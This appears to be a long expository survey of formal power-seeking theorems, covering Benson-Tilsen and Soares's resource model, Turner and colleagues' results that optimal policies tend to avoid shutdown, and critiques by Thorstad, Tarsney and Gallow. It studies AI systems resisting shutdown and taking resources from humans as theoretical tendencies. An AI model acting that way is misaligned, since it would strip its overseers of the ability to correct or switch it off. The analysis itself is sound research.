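For an agent with w = 0, the paper proves a much stronger result than "takes at least one unit". If the regions the agent cares about contain at least m 0s between them, every optimal policy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. One bit may be left when the burned bits and the 0s to flip don't pair up. With four bits in h and five 0s elsewhere, for example, the agent can burn three bits in h and one of the five 0s, then flip the remaining four. Burning the last bit in h as well would give it energy it can't use.

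For an agent that values 1s in h, the paper proves that at most one 0 remains there at the end, since the agent could burn one leftover 0 to flip another. It concludes that, "whatever A's values are, it does not leave region h alone". This is slightly too strong, because the agent with w = 0.75 in the table does best by leaving every bit of h unchanged, h having started in the state it likes most. Few starting arrangements are like this, however. If h has some 0s and its inhabitants want them to stay where they are, an agent that values 1s in h will disturb them just as an indifferent agent would.

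Whether the agent takes energy from h also depends on how much energy it can use. If there is a third region with four bits, and the agent is indifferent to both this region and h, it can get the four units it can use in a from the third region, h, or both. Every optimal policy burns at least four bits across these two regions, but some leave h untouched. Theorem 2 no longer applies to h, because u is already 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy elsewhere would not by itself lead an agent to leave humans alone, but in their model this depends on the agent being able to use more than the other regions can supply.

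### The assumptions behind the theorems

The proofs rely on spare resources never doing harm. Resources affect a region only after the agent allocates them there, and whatever it leaves unallocated carries over to the next step. The agent can therefore ignore any excess, so a larger pool is a case of option inclusion. Real stockpiles, however, can do harm. Petrol stored in a garage, for example, can leak, catch fire or alarm the neighbours. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke responses that reduce their value.

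Utility also has to split into separate amounts for each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume this so they can describe an agent that values a region only as a means, but many preferences don't split. Suppose the agent in the two-region example cares about the number of positions at which h and a both have a 1. It can get two such matches by burning two bits in a and leaving h alone. Burning bits in h can't get it a third, because each bit burned there destroys a possible match. This agent isn't indifferent to h, yet no number attached to h alone describes what h is worth to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that physics has no built-in boundaries between regions, whereas in their model smoke from a fire in one region can't drift into the next.

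Only the final state counts, so the agent doesn't care how long anything takes or what happens along the way. Burning all of h and flipping all of a takes five steps, while flipping two bits in a with a's own energy takes three, but this difference doesn't affect the result in the table. If each step subtracted 0.2 from the agent's total, the totals would be 3 for burning h and 1.4 + 4w for leaving it alone, and the threshold for w would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. A large enough penalty per step would protect h even from an agent that didn't care about it at all.

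Only the agent makes plans in the model. Other people can appear only as part of the rule for how a region changes. Since each region's next state depends only on its own present state and the agent's action there, the inhabitants of h can resist inside h, but they can't retaliate in region a or seize resources that the agent hasn't brought to h. According to the paper, the model can handle several agents only if we assume that its agent already has a general way to predict the results of its actions in regions where others live.

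The agent also knows every rule and can find the best policy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this comes close to assuming omniscience, and that their model isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited knowledge and computing power would start behaving this way.

They are also dissatisfied that the agent stands outside its universe. It has no body in any region, so nothing can damage it and its thinking uses no energy. They could represent the agent's death as a state of some region that leaves it with no effective actions, or extra computing power as a resource that lets it act more often, but they call such devices ad hoc.

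### What makes something a resource

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner (2019) objected that the result holds only for utility functions that depend on "resources", and asked what resources are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them. Read literally, the second question doesn't fit the model, because U does not depend on the resource pool. But Theorem 2 works only if extra resources let the agent get more than u, which is assumed as a premise. The contents of the pool and the actions it makes available are also stipulated.

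Turner prefers to explain why something counts as a resource in terms of the agent's situation. Money gives a person on Earth more control over the future, but it would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Turner's own theorems therefore use a Markov decision process with no separate category of resources.

In a review posted under Turner's article, John Wentworth replied that this makes resources hard to discuss. If each state of the world is a single undivided object, nobody can say that an agent controls one part of it and cares about another, or that two agents are competing for the same thing. Wentworth gave the example of a real-time strategy game, in which players move and destroy many units and buildings. Over a long game, mainly a few resource counts matter, because making or destroying anything else uses some of those resources up. Agents that want to influence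 distant events will therefore compete for the few nearby things that let them do so. Turner largely agreed, and added that a more detailed theory probably should depend on how one divides up the state of the world.

The regions model already has the structure Wentworth asked for, since the agent's pool is the only link between regions. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume this link, so their theorems can't show why energy or money should serve as that link in the real world.

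### Who chooses the weight on region h

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticized the model under the name "Regional Allocation Model". Unlike the Bit Universe, the model he describes adds up utility over all time steps and lets the agent burn only 1s. The second change alone would move the threshold in the example from one half to one, since region a could no longer supply any of its own energy. His objections don't depend on either change.

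Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since nobody needed a theorem to know that an agent with no concern for people might treat them badly. Theorem 3 interests him more because it covers agents that do care about people. He accepts that such an agent would sometimes move resources out of the region where people live, but he argues that most decision-makers do this kind of thing and often should. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that the agent is likely to find it worthwhile to take so much that humanity permanently loses power, and the theorems don't show that.

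Thorstad also argues that philosophers have long studied such trade-offs and proposed many ways to block the worst of them. A designer might forbid certain actions, give priority to regions that are badly off, make the agent averse to risk, or bound its utility. He asks why an agent clever enough to overpower humanity should have preferences as crude as a weighted count of 1s.

Of these remedies, aversion to risk would change nothing in the model, because the model contains no chance. A bound on total utility wouldn't help either if it only compressed the scale and left every policy in the same order, and utility is already bounded because the number of states is finite. A limit on how much each region can contribute could help. If 1s in region a after the second added nothing, the agent would gain nothing by burning h. A rule against burning anything in h would also protect it, by removing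 the option.

Thorstad's most direct objection is about the weight w, which the model takes as given. In practice the designers would presumably choose w, and he thinks they could easily make it large. The agent would then be inclined to move resources into the human region. This happens in the Bit Universe when h starts with two 1s and two 0s and w is 2. The best policy burns three bits in a and uses the energy to flip both 0s in h and the one bit left in a.

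The inhabitants of h benefit from this only if they wanted more 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worry that they won't benefit, because they think human preferences are complicated and unlikely to coincide with whatever the agent maximizes. Thorstad replies that this claim is important but that the theorems don't support it. The two sides agree on more than this suggests, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves recommend either giving powerful agents the right incentives toward the regions where people live or not building unrestricted maximizers at all. The two sides disagree about how hard those incentives would be to specify, which no calculation with bits can settle.

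The model doesn't show how common a low weight would be among possible agents, either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents will have a strong incentive" to gather resources when doing so yields more than it uses and makes other actions possible. But each of their theorems covers one utility function at a time and depends only on whether that function meets certain conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't define a set of utility functions or a way to count its members, so "most" expresses their judgement about which goals an agent is likely to have.

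## What "most goals" means: counting reward functions at a fork

Turner and colleagues supplied the missing way to count goals in their paper on optimal policies, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They take one reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and ask what an optimal policy would do in each case, whereas Yudkowsky's test counted programs.

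### One end state against three

A robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a cupboard, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to a kitchen, a library and a workshop. Once the robot enters the cupboard or one of the three rooms, it stays there for good, so these four places are the *end states*. The robot maximizes its average reward per step over the long run, so the reward it collects on the way makes no difference.

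Suppose the cupboard is worth 10, the kitchen 6, the library 3 and the workshop 0, so the robot goes left to the cupboard. These four rewards can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on the cupboard in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so going right is optimal for 75% of the arrangements.

With n end states on the right and one on the left, each of the n + 1 end states gets the highest reward equally often. The larger branch is therefore optimal for

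n/(n + 1)

of the arrangements, which is 50% when n is 1, 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99. The robot doesn't need to like having a choice. In each arrangement it wants one particular place, and that place is usually on the right.

The formula requires a single best end state. If two of the four rewards are 10, the two branches tie whenever one of them is in the cupboard, which happens in half of the arrangements. The right branch is strictly better in the other half, so the left branch is never strictly better.

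*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version of this count. Its example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and surviving is best in four of them.

The theorem concerns a smaller set of outcomes, A, and a larger set, B. Suppose there are n ways of shuffling the rewards that each turn any arrangement favouring A into a permitted arrangement favouring B, and that different shuffles never produce the same arrangement. Then at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A, because each arrangement favouring A can be matched with n different ones favouring B, and no two share a match. The 2021 paper had proved only the case where n is 1, in which at least as many arrangements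 favour B as favour A, and had left open whether a larger environment would strengthen the tendency.

The theorem also covers some agents that aren't optimal, such as one that picks an end state at random, which goes right 75% of the time whatever the rewards are. It doesn't cover an agent that always goes left, because rearranging the rewards never changes what that agent does.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

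The fork is easy to count because each option is a single place where the robot stops. To compare options in other environments, Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how many times the agent can expect to be in each state if it follows a given policy, with a visit t steps from now counting as γ^t of a visit, where γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy is then

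value = sum over all states of (discounted visits to the state × reward of the state).

With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 discounted visits to it. An agent that alternates between two states makes 4/3 discounted visits to the one it starts in and 2/3 to the other. If each visit to the first state gives a reward of 3 and each visit to the second gives 9, alternating has a value of 4 + 6 = 10, and staying in the first has a value of 2 × 3 = 6.

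The paper's main example is a small map. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. It can never come back. Each room has an entrance and two further states:

- In the left room, the agent can stay in L1 or step over to L2, but from L2 it has to return to L1.
- In the right room, it can stay in either R1 or R2, or move between them.

Shutdown is a *terminal state*, meaning that every action leaves the agent where it is.

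Swapping the labels L1 and R1, L2 and R2, and the two entrances turns everything the agent could do in the left room into something it could do in the right room. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, for example. The options in the right room therefore contain a *copy* of the options in the left room. The definition allows only relabellings that swap states in pairs or leave them unchanged. The right room also offers the option of settling in R2, which has no counterpart on the left because the agent can't settle in L2.

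Having a copy of the left room's options on the right is a weaker condition than option inclusion. An agent that enters the right room can never visit L1, so if it cares only about L1, it should go left. This means there is no guarantee for every reward function, as there was for the permission to gather resources. Turner and colleagues instead compare how many reward functions favour each side. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the right as favour the left.

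Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among all the permutations of one reward function, which they call its *orbit*. Each permutation counts as a vote for the option that is better under it, and ties count for neither. An option is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it gets at least as many votes as the other option. This is a weak sense of "most", because an even split satisfies it, and so does a tie under every permutation.

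The same definition works for an observer who has only a probability distribution over the agent's possible reward functions. The observer then counts the permutations of that distribution. If the observer treats each state's reward as an independent draw from the same source, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so there is only one to count. In that case, the option with the copy is at least as likely to be optimal as the other.

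### The three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, available to the agent in its current state. It requires the visit distributions available after a to contain a copy of those available after b. It also requires that the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking one of these actions now, or an action with the same effects. Action a is then optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If a also offers an extra option that would be the unique best choice for some reward function, the reverse claim is false for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. On the map, this proves that going right tends to be better than going left.

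On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who needs groceries and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. After the insult, the person can do only some of the things they could have done after asking for a lift. The paper applies the same reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase closes off options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

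Exact copies are rare. Theorem 6.13, which covers the robot's fork, is easier to apply because it ignores what happens along the way. It assumes that the agent maximizes average reward, and it compares the long-run shares of time the agent could spend in each state. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns, D, contains a copy of another set, D′, and no state in either set appears in any remaining pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in D is optimal at least as often as ending up in D′. As before, the reverse is false if D has an extra pattern that could be uniquely best.

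Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is optimal at least as often as staying in the first state. If there are at least three such states in all, the same claim with the two outcomes swapped is false.

Shutdown is such a state, so agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up shut down. The corollary also applies to R1, or to a spot in the middle of a kitchen floor, because at least one of the other places usually offers more reward. A robot that doesn't settle in the middle of the floor may still walk across it, but it can't pass through shutdown on its way to something else, so an agent that doesn't end up shut down must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments optimal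 policies tend to avoid being shut down.

The corollary doesn't cover less patient agents. Suppose a robot can shut down at once, or enter a hall and then choose one of two rooms. The rewards 100, 99, 90 and 0 are shuffled among shutdown, the hall and the two rooms. If the robot maximizes average reward, shutting down is best in 8 of the 24 arrangements. With a discount factor of 0.5, the hall's reward gets half the weight in the value of going on, and shutting down is best in 14 of the 24. Three of the four rewards are nearly equal, so the robot mainly needs to avoid the place worth 0, and if it goes on, it can choose between the rooms but must pass through the hall.

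In restating the theorems, Thorstad extends the preference for either room over shutdown to every discount factor. Proposition 6.9 doesn't support this, because an agent entering a room spends its first step at the entrance, and no relabelling can turn a path that is in shutdown from the first step onward into one whose first state differs from the later ones.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, the value of the best policy from a state measures how well the agent can achieve one goal from there, so they average this value over many reward functions. They make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1:

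POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [best value from s − reward of s].

The average depends on which reward functions go into it. The paper's example draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

An agent that has shut down gets the same reward at every step, so its power is 1/2. From R1, an agent can move to the better of two states and stay there, so its power is 2/3. From L1, it can be in the better of L1 and L2 after one step, but after two steps it is in L1 either way, and this pattern repeats. With a discount factor of 0.5, the odd-numbered steps carry two thirds of the weight and the even-numbered steps one third, so its power is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18.

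| State | Power at discount factor γ | Power at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1, with one place to stay | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| R1, with two places to stay | 2/3 | 0.67 |

If the average covered a single reward function that rewards only shutdown, shutdown would have the most power of the three. Turner and colleagues therefore also make this comparison by counting, this time over distributions of reward. A state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much power under most of these distributions.

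The measure also assumes the agent always finds its best policy. As the paper points out, there is a policy under which the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. An agent that can't find the right action among a huge number may be better off in a state with fewer options that it knows how to use.

An optimal policy doesn't always move toward states with more power. For example, suppose an agent is outside a row of rooms, A, B and C, and can step into either A or B. It can then move from A to B and from B to C, or stay in any room, but it can't go back. The agent can end up in any of the three rooms from A, so if its discount factor is very close to 1, the power of A is 3/4, the average for the best of three draws. The power of B is only 2/3. But the agent should step into A only if A is the best room, which happens a third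 of the time. Otherwise A is a detour on the way to B or C. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same values. On AXRP, Turner compared it to someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one and could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that last place. Most people want to go somewhere they can already reach, so they would leave at once without upgrading.

Seeking power tends to be optimal at a fork whose branches share no end states, because the agent can't choose the smaller branch now and switch to the larger one later.

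### Resources as a conjecture

The theorems show that optimal policies tend to keep options open and, when the agent maximizes average reward, to avoid a terminal state such as shutdown. They hold for finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They don't show that the agent gathers resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and say that they are extrapolating from their results.

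A proof would need a model in which the agent could take resources from others, and an argument that the options after taking those resources contain a copy of the options after not taking them. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI systems.

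Thorstad considers two arguments that might close the gap. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could also remove options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. The second rests on the power measure itself. But power in this sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

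Thorstad also questions how much the shutdown result adds to the case for danger. The result suggests that people may have trouble switching off an agent that is already doing something harmful, but not that the agent would do something harmful in the first place.

### Adding harmless end states

If optimal policies tend toward the larger set of options, a designer could make the harmless set larger. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state on the map with a network of states he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by the paper's own theorem most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

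The same change reverses the result for the robot's fork. If nine harmless end states replace the cupboard, there are twelve end states, and only three are on the right. The share of arrangements for which going right is optimal drops from 75% to 25%, although the kitchen, the library and the workshop have not changed.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could deal with the threat by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would recognize the trick, because it would value Dreamland's similar states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand ways of counting sheep should be treated as one option, we can't use the number of states on a branch to predict what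 the agent will do, and we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The first option, building a Dreamland, is a weaker solution than it sounds because it would attract agents whose rewards were assigned to states at random, and nobody intends to build such agents. A system trained to run a warehouse would have no reason to enter if it got no reward for counting sheep. But its designers can't conclude much from the original 75% either, since that figure also came from assigning rewards at random.

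The second option also raises a problem for the larger branch. The kitchen, the library and the workshop count as three options only because the rewards distinguish between them. For a robot rewarded only for being warm, they may count as a single option.

### Who decides how many states there are

Dreamland changes the agent's environment, but some critics think changing only its description would be enough. *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on Turner's website, quotes two versions of the objection. In one, a modeller declares that what looks like a single end state is really a million states that seem similar to us, so most reward functions favour it. In the other, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state. No two histories then lead to the same state, so the map becomes an evenly branching tree and every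 state has equal power.

Turner once agreed with this objection but now rejects it. A trained policy takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and outputs an action. Once engineers have decided how to encode the observations and actions, the rules of the environment determine the states and how they connect, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on its present observation and action. Someone who says that dying to the red ghost in Pac-Man is really "5 googolplex" different states is making a false claim about how the system encodes the game. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because reward functions could tell all those deaths apart. This amounts to accepting the first of Thorstad's two options, at least for a system that did encode so many states.

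Turner's answer shows that a modeller can't get whatever result she likes by redescribing a finished system. But the result still depends on details that seem to have little to do with power. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if Pac-Man always ended on the same blank "game over" screen, with no score and no picture of the maze. Turner replied that agents maximizing average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. Every finished game would lead to the same end state, so surviving longer wouldn't give them access to more end states. Filan said he wouldn't expect smart agents to behave this way. Turner agreed that the model fits badly there and suggested looking at agents that care a great deal about the future but still discount it slightly.

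The count also depends on what the reward function scores. Turner and Tadepalli use the opening of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that only going down keeps the player alive. If the reward function scores the first move itself, most reward functions favour one of the other four moves. If it scores where the player ends up, most favour going down, because a surviving player can reach many more places. On AXRP, Turner described utility functions that score the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In environments without chance, just as many of these functions favour one action as any other, and no instrumental goal is convergent.

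An observer therefore has to know what the agent's goals are about before counting them, because the tendencies in the theorems arise from goals about distant outcomes but not from goals about whole histories. Turner's answer settles what states a particular system has, but predicting systems that don't exist yet also requires guessing how engineers will build them.

### Whether permuted values say anything about an actual agent

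Even if everyone agreed on the states, an agent would still act on its own reward function, not on permutations of it. Thorstad therefore calls facts about the permutations "motivationally inert". He suggests that the most natural way to make them relevant is to say that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because it could easily have had the same values in a different arrangement, and most of those arrangements would have led it to resist.

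Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is the best outcome in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of these numbers, so 75% of them favour a crime, the same share as at the fork. This doesn't show that he narrowly avoided a life of crime, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some arrangements far likelier than others. Adding more crimes to the list would also increase the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. He thinks the same holds for an intelligent agent that learns its values in a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment. In the earlier working paper, he also argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a count that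 leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that the count was only meant as a default. Turner and colleagues say that under the conditions of the theorems, and "in the absence of prior information", one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. They add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and they grant in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others. They still think it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the count describes what happens when the effort to choose a reward function fails completely, and the objection is about how often and how badly it fails.

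An example with invented numbers shows how much the second part matters. Suppose designers try to make the robot at the fork prefer the cupboard, and succeed with probability 0.9. When they fail, the rewards are distributed among the end states at random. The robot then goes right with probability 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. With 999 rooms on the right instead of three, the probability would rise only to just under 10%. If the designers succeeded only half the time, the probability would be 37.5% even with three rooms.

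Failures may not be random either. A designer who gets a reward function slightly wrong probably ends up with one that resembles the intended one, and whether these near misses favour the cupboard or the rooms depends on how the mistakes arise. If mistakes tend to reward the robot for staying active, or tend to leave the reward for the cupboard intact, that tendency would matter more than the number of rooms. The theorems treat every permutation alike, so they can't help decide between these possibilities.

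## Choices that open some options and close others

An agent that stops to gather resources usually has to give something up, so real choices rarely have option inclusion. Suppose a town will build a library, a pool or a skate park on an empty plot, each equally likely. An agent that cares which one gets built could spend a month raising enough money to guarantee the library or the pool, but the only builder interested in the skate park won't wait a month. Raising money would give the agent far more control but rule out one of the three outcomes.

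An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can still predict that it will probably raise the money. Let the agent's favourite outcome have utility 1, its least favourite 0, and the remaining one x. If the agent leaves the town to decide, its expected utility is (1 + x)/3. If it raises the money, it gets 1 when its favourite is the library or the pool, and x when its favourite is the skate park. Raising the money is therefore the worse choice only when the agent prefers the skate park and x is below one half. If each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent has at least a two in three chance of raising the money, whatever the observer believes about x.

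This prediction depends on the details of one choice. Tarsney looks for general features of a choice that would let an observer predict what a random agent does.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney puts three conditions on the distribution that a random agent's utility function comes from. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is, as in the permutation counts of Turner and colleagues. The distribution can't rule out any range of utility functions. It must also give zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally, since such an agent would have effectively no goals.

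Now take a rule that ranks the branches of decision trees. If an agent has to choose between two branches and the rule puts one above the other, the rule is

- *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one,
- *strictly convergent* if it is more likely to choose the higher branch, and
- *absolutely convergent* if it chooses the higher branch with probability 1.

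The rule has to pass for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Strict convergence is still a modest property, because a 50.1% chance of choosing the higher branch is enough. Tarsney remarks that the exact figure may not matter much to someone worried about catastrophe, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

### Four ways to rank branches by power

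Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider", and the table illustrates each with the town's three outcomes. The agent can also choose at random between its available plans, so it can bring about mixtures of the listed lotteries too.

| Relation | Narrower branch | Wider branch | Convergence |
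|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Library or pool, as the agent chooses | Library, pool or park, as the agent chooses | Strict |
| Interiority | One third each | Any one outcome raised to 1/2, the others at 1/4 | Absolute |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Library | Pool or park, as the agent chooses | Weak |
| Interiority after relabelling | Library 60%, pool 20%, park 20% | Pool at least 50%, and the agent decides which outcome gets the other 50% | Strict |

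In the familiar case of inclusion, one branch leaves open everything the other does. Proposition 1 states that this case is strictly convergent. In the table's example, the extra option helps only agents whose favourite is the park, which is a third of them if no two outcomes tie. The rest do equally well on either branch and toss a coin, so two thirds of all agents choose the wider branch.

Tarsney calls the stronger condition, in which the wider branch extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, *interiority*. The agent can then always improve on its old best option, so interiority is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). In the table, any agent with a favourite can raise that favourite from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent with two joint favourites also gains by raising either one.

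The other two relations ignore which outcomes a branch offers. A branch that offers the pool or the park doesn't include one that offers only the library, but it does if we swap the labels "library" and "pool" in the second branch. Under Proposition 3, inclusion after relabelling is weakly convergent. Since the distribution treats all outcomes alike, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse.

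However, adding lotteries to the copy may not make agents any more likely to choose it. Tarsney gives an example in which one branch leads to a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, say the library, the pool and the park. The other branch lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The park's chance is always 1/6, so the agent takes the first branch if it prefers the library to the pool and the second if it prefers the pool. Both cases are equally likely. The relation isn't strictly convergent because the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have taken the second branch anyway.

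Proposition 4 restores strict convergence by requiring the wider branch to surround the relabelled copy. In the last row of the table, the copy gives the library 20%, the pool 60% and the park 20%. A random agent is equally likely to prefer the original lottery or the copy, and every agent that prefers the copy takes the wider branch. Some agents that slightly prefer the original also take the wider branch. For example, if an agent values the library at 1, the pool at 0.9 and the park at 0, the original is worth 0.78 to it, but the wider branch is worth 0.95. Because of these agents, more than half of all agents take the wider branch. The share is about 69% if the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that likes the library best and the pool least still takes the narrower branch.

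### Whether resources widen the range in every direction

If the branch with more money, energy or computing power surrounds the branch with less, then by Proposition 2 a random agent is almost certain to gather resources. But Tarsney calls the connection between resources and interiority "a bit more tenuous" than those for survival and information.

With only a small idealization, survival includes every option that destruction offers. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it faces one fixed lottery over outcomes. The idealization is that the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information similarly preserves the agent's options, as in Good's theorem, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

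Resources have to help with every possible end, not just leave the agent's old options intact, and the agent must not already be able to guarantee or exclude any outcome without them. For example, an agent that can make sure the park isn't built has a lottery that gives the park a probability of 0. No branch can surround that lottery, because no probability can go lower. Gathering resources also must not use up anything that affects the result. In the fundraising example, the agent loses its chance of getting the park when it raises money, so that branch neither surrounds nor includes the one where it doesn't.

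Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that cost-free power is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will use them. Tarsney points out that Gallow's definition depends on the agent's ends, whereas an observer can apply inclusion and interiority without knowing those ends. He also thinks his own simple results are worth having because they cover survival and information as special cases and imply that an agent may accept some risk to reach the wider branch.

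### Why no ranking covers every choice

None of the four relations ranks the two branches of the fundraising example. If the agent leaves the town to decide, every outcome has a one in three chance, and relabelling doesn't change that. If it raises the money, no plan gives the park any chance. Yet at least two thirds of random agents raise the money, so the four relations don't capture everything an observer can predict. Tarsney says that other, less demanding relations are also strictly convergent, but his Proposition 5 shows that they can't be extended to rank every pair of branches.

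The proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four, the agent chooses between these branches:

- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- It can raise one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/6 each.

An agent that is content with all but one of the four outcomes values three of them at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the fourth, and 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 if it instead raises the probability of one of the good outcomes to 1/2. An agent that wants only one outcome values that one at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the good one.

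More generally, the agent should rule out its worst outcome if its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst combined. An observer will predict the first branch if they expect agents to be easy to please, and the second if they expect them to be hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions made up almost entirely of either sort of agent. Whichever branch a ranking ranks higher, most agents will choose the other under some permitted distribution. A ranking of all branches by power therefore can't be even weakly convergent.

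A numerical measure of power has the same problem. Tarsney considers one that finds the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages the results. In the example, the agent can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 in the branch where it raises an outcome's probability, compared with 1/3 in the branch where it rules one out. The highest probability for any pair is 2/3 in both branches. For sets of three, it is 1 when the agent rules out an outcome and 5/6 when it raises one. There are four single outcomes and four sets of three, so the differences cancel and both branches score 31/48. But neither an agent that is easy to please nor one that is hard to please is indifferent between the branches.

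Resources can help an agent in different ways. If it must choose between armour and fuel, armour might protect it from the worst results, while fuel might help it reach the best ones. An observer who knows only that both are resources can't tell which the agent will gather first.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow studies a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead Sia to do. Like Thorstad, Gallow is concerned with what an agent will pursue, not just what would be useful to it. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk.

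Sia's desires assign a number to each *world*. In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum discussions, Gallow explains that a world covers all of history and every region of space. The random draw meets three conditions:

1. Every world has the same expected value.
2. A value some distance above this average is as likely as one equally far below it.
3. Learning how much Sia values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others.

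Tarsney assumes neither the second condition nor the third. Together, these conditions give only even odds in the four-outcome example, because under them an agent that is content with all but one outcome is exactly as likely as an agent that wants only one.

Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because replacing each world's value with one equally far on the other side of the average turns any set of desires that favours the first act into an equally likely set that favours the second.

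If Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow calls this a *bias*, meaning only that Sia chooses a particular act with probability above 1/n when there are n acts. Gallow finds three biases.

The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. To measure this, Gallow squares the probability of each world an act could lead to, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is 1 for an act with a guaranteed outcome, about 0.71 for two equally likely worlds and 0.5 for four. If values follow a bell curve and no world could result from more than one act, Sia is more likely to choose an act with a higher score. This is because Sia might love or hate a guaranteed outcome, while an average over many outcomes is usually middling and so is rarely the highest.

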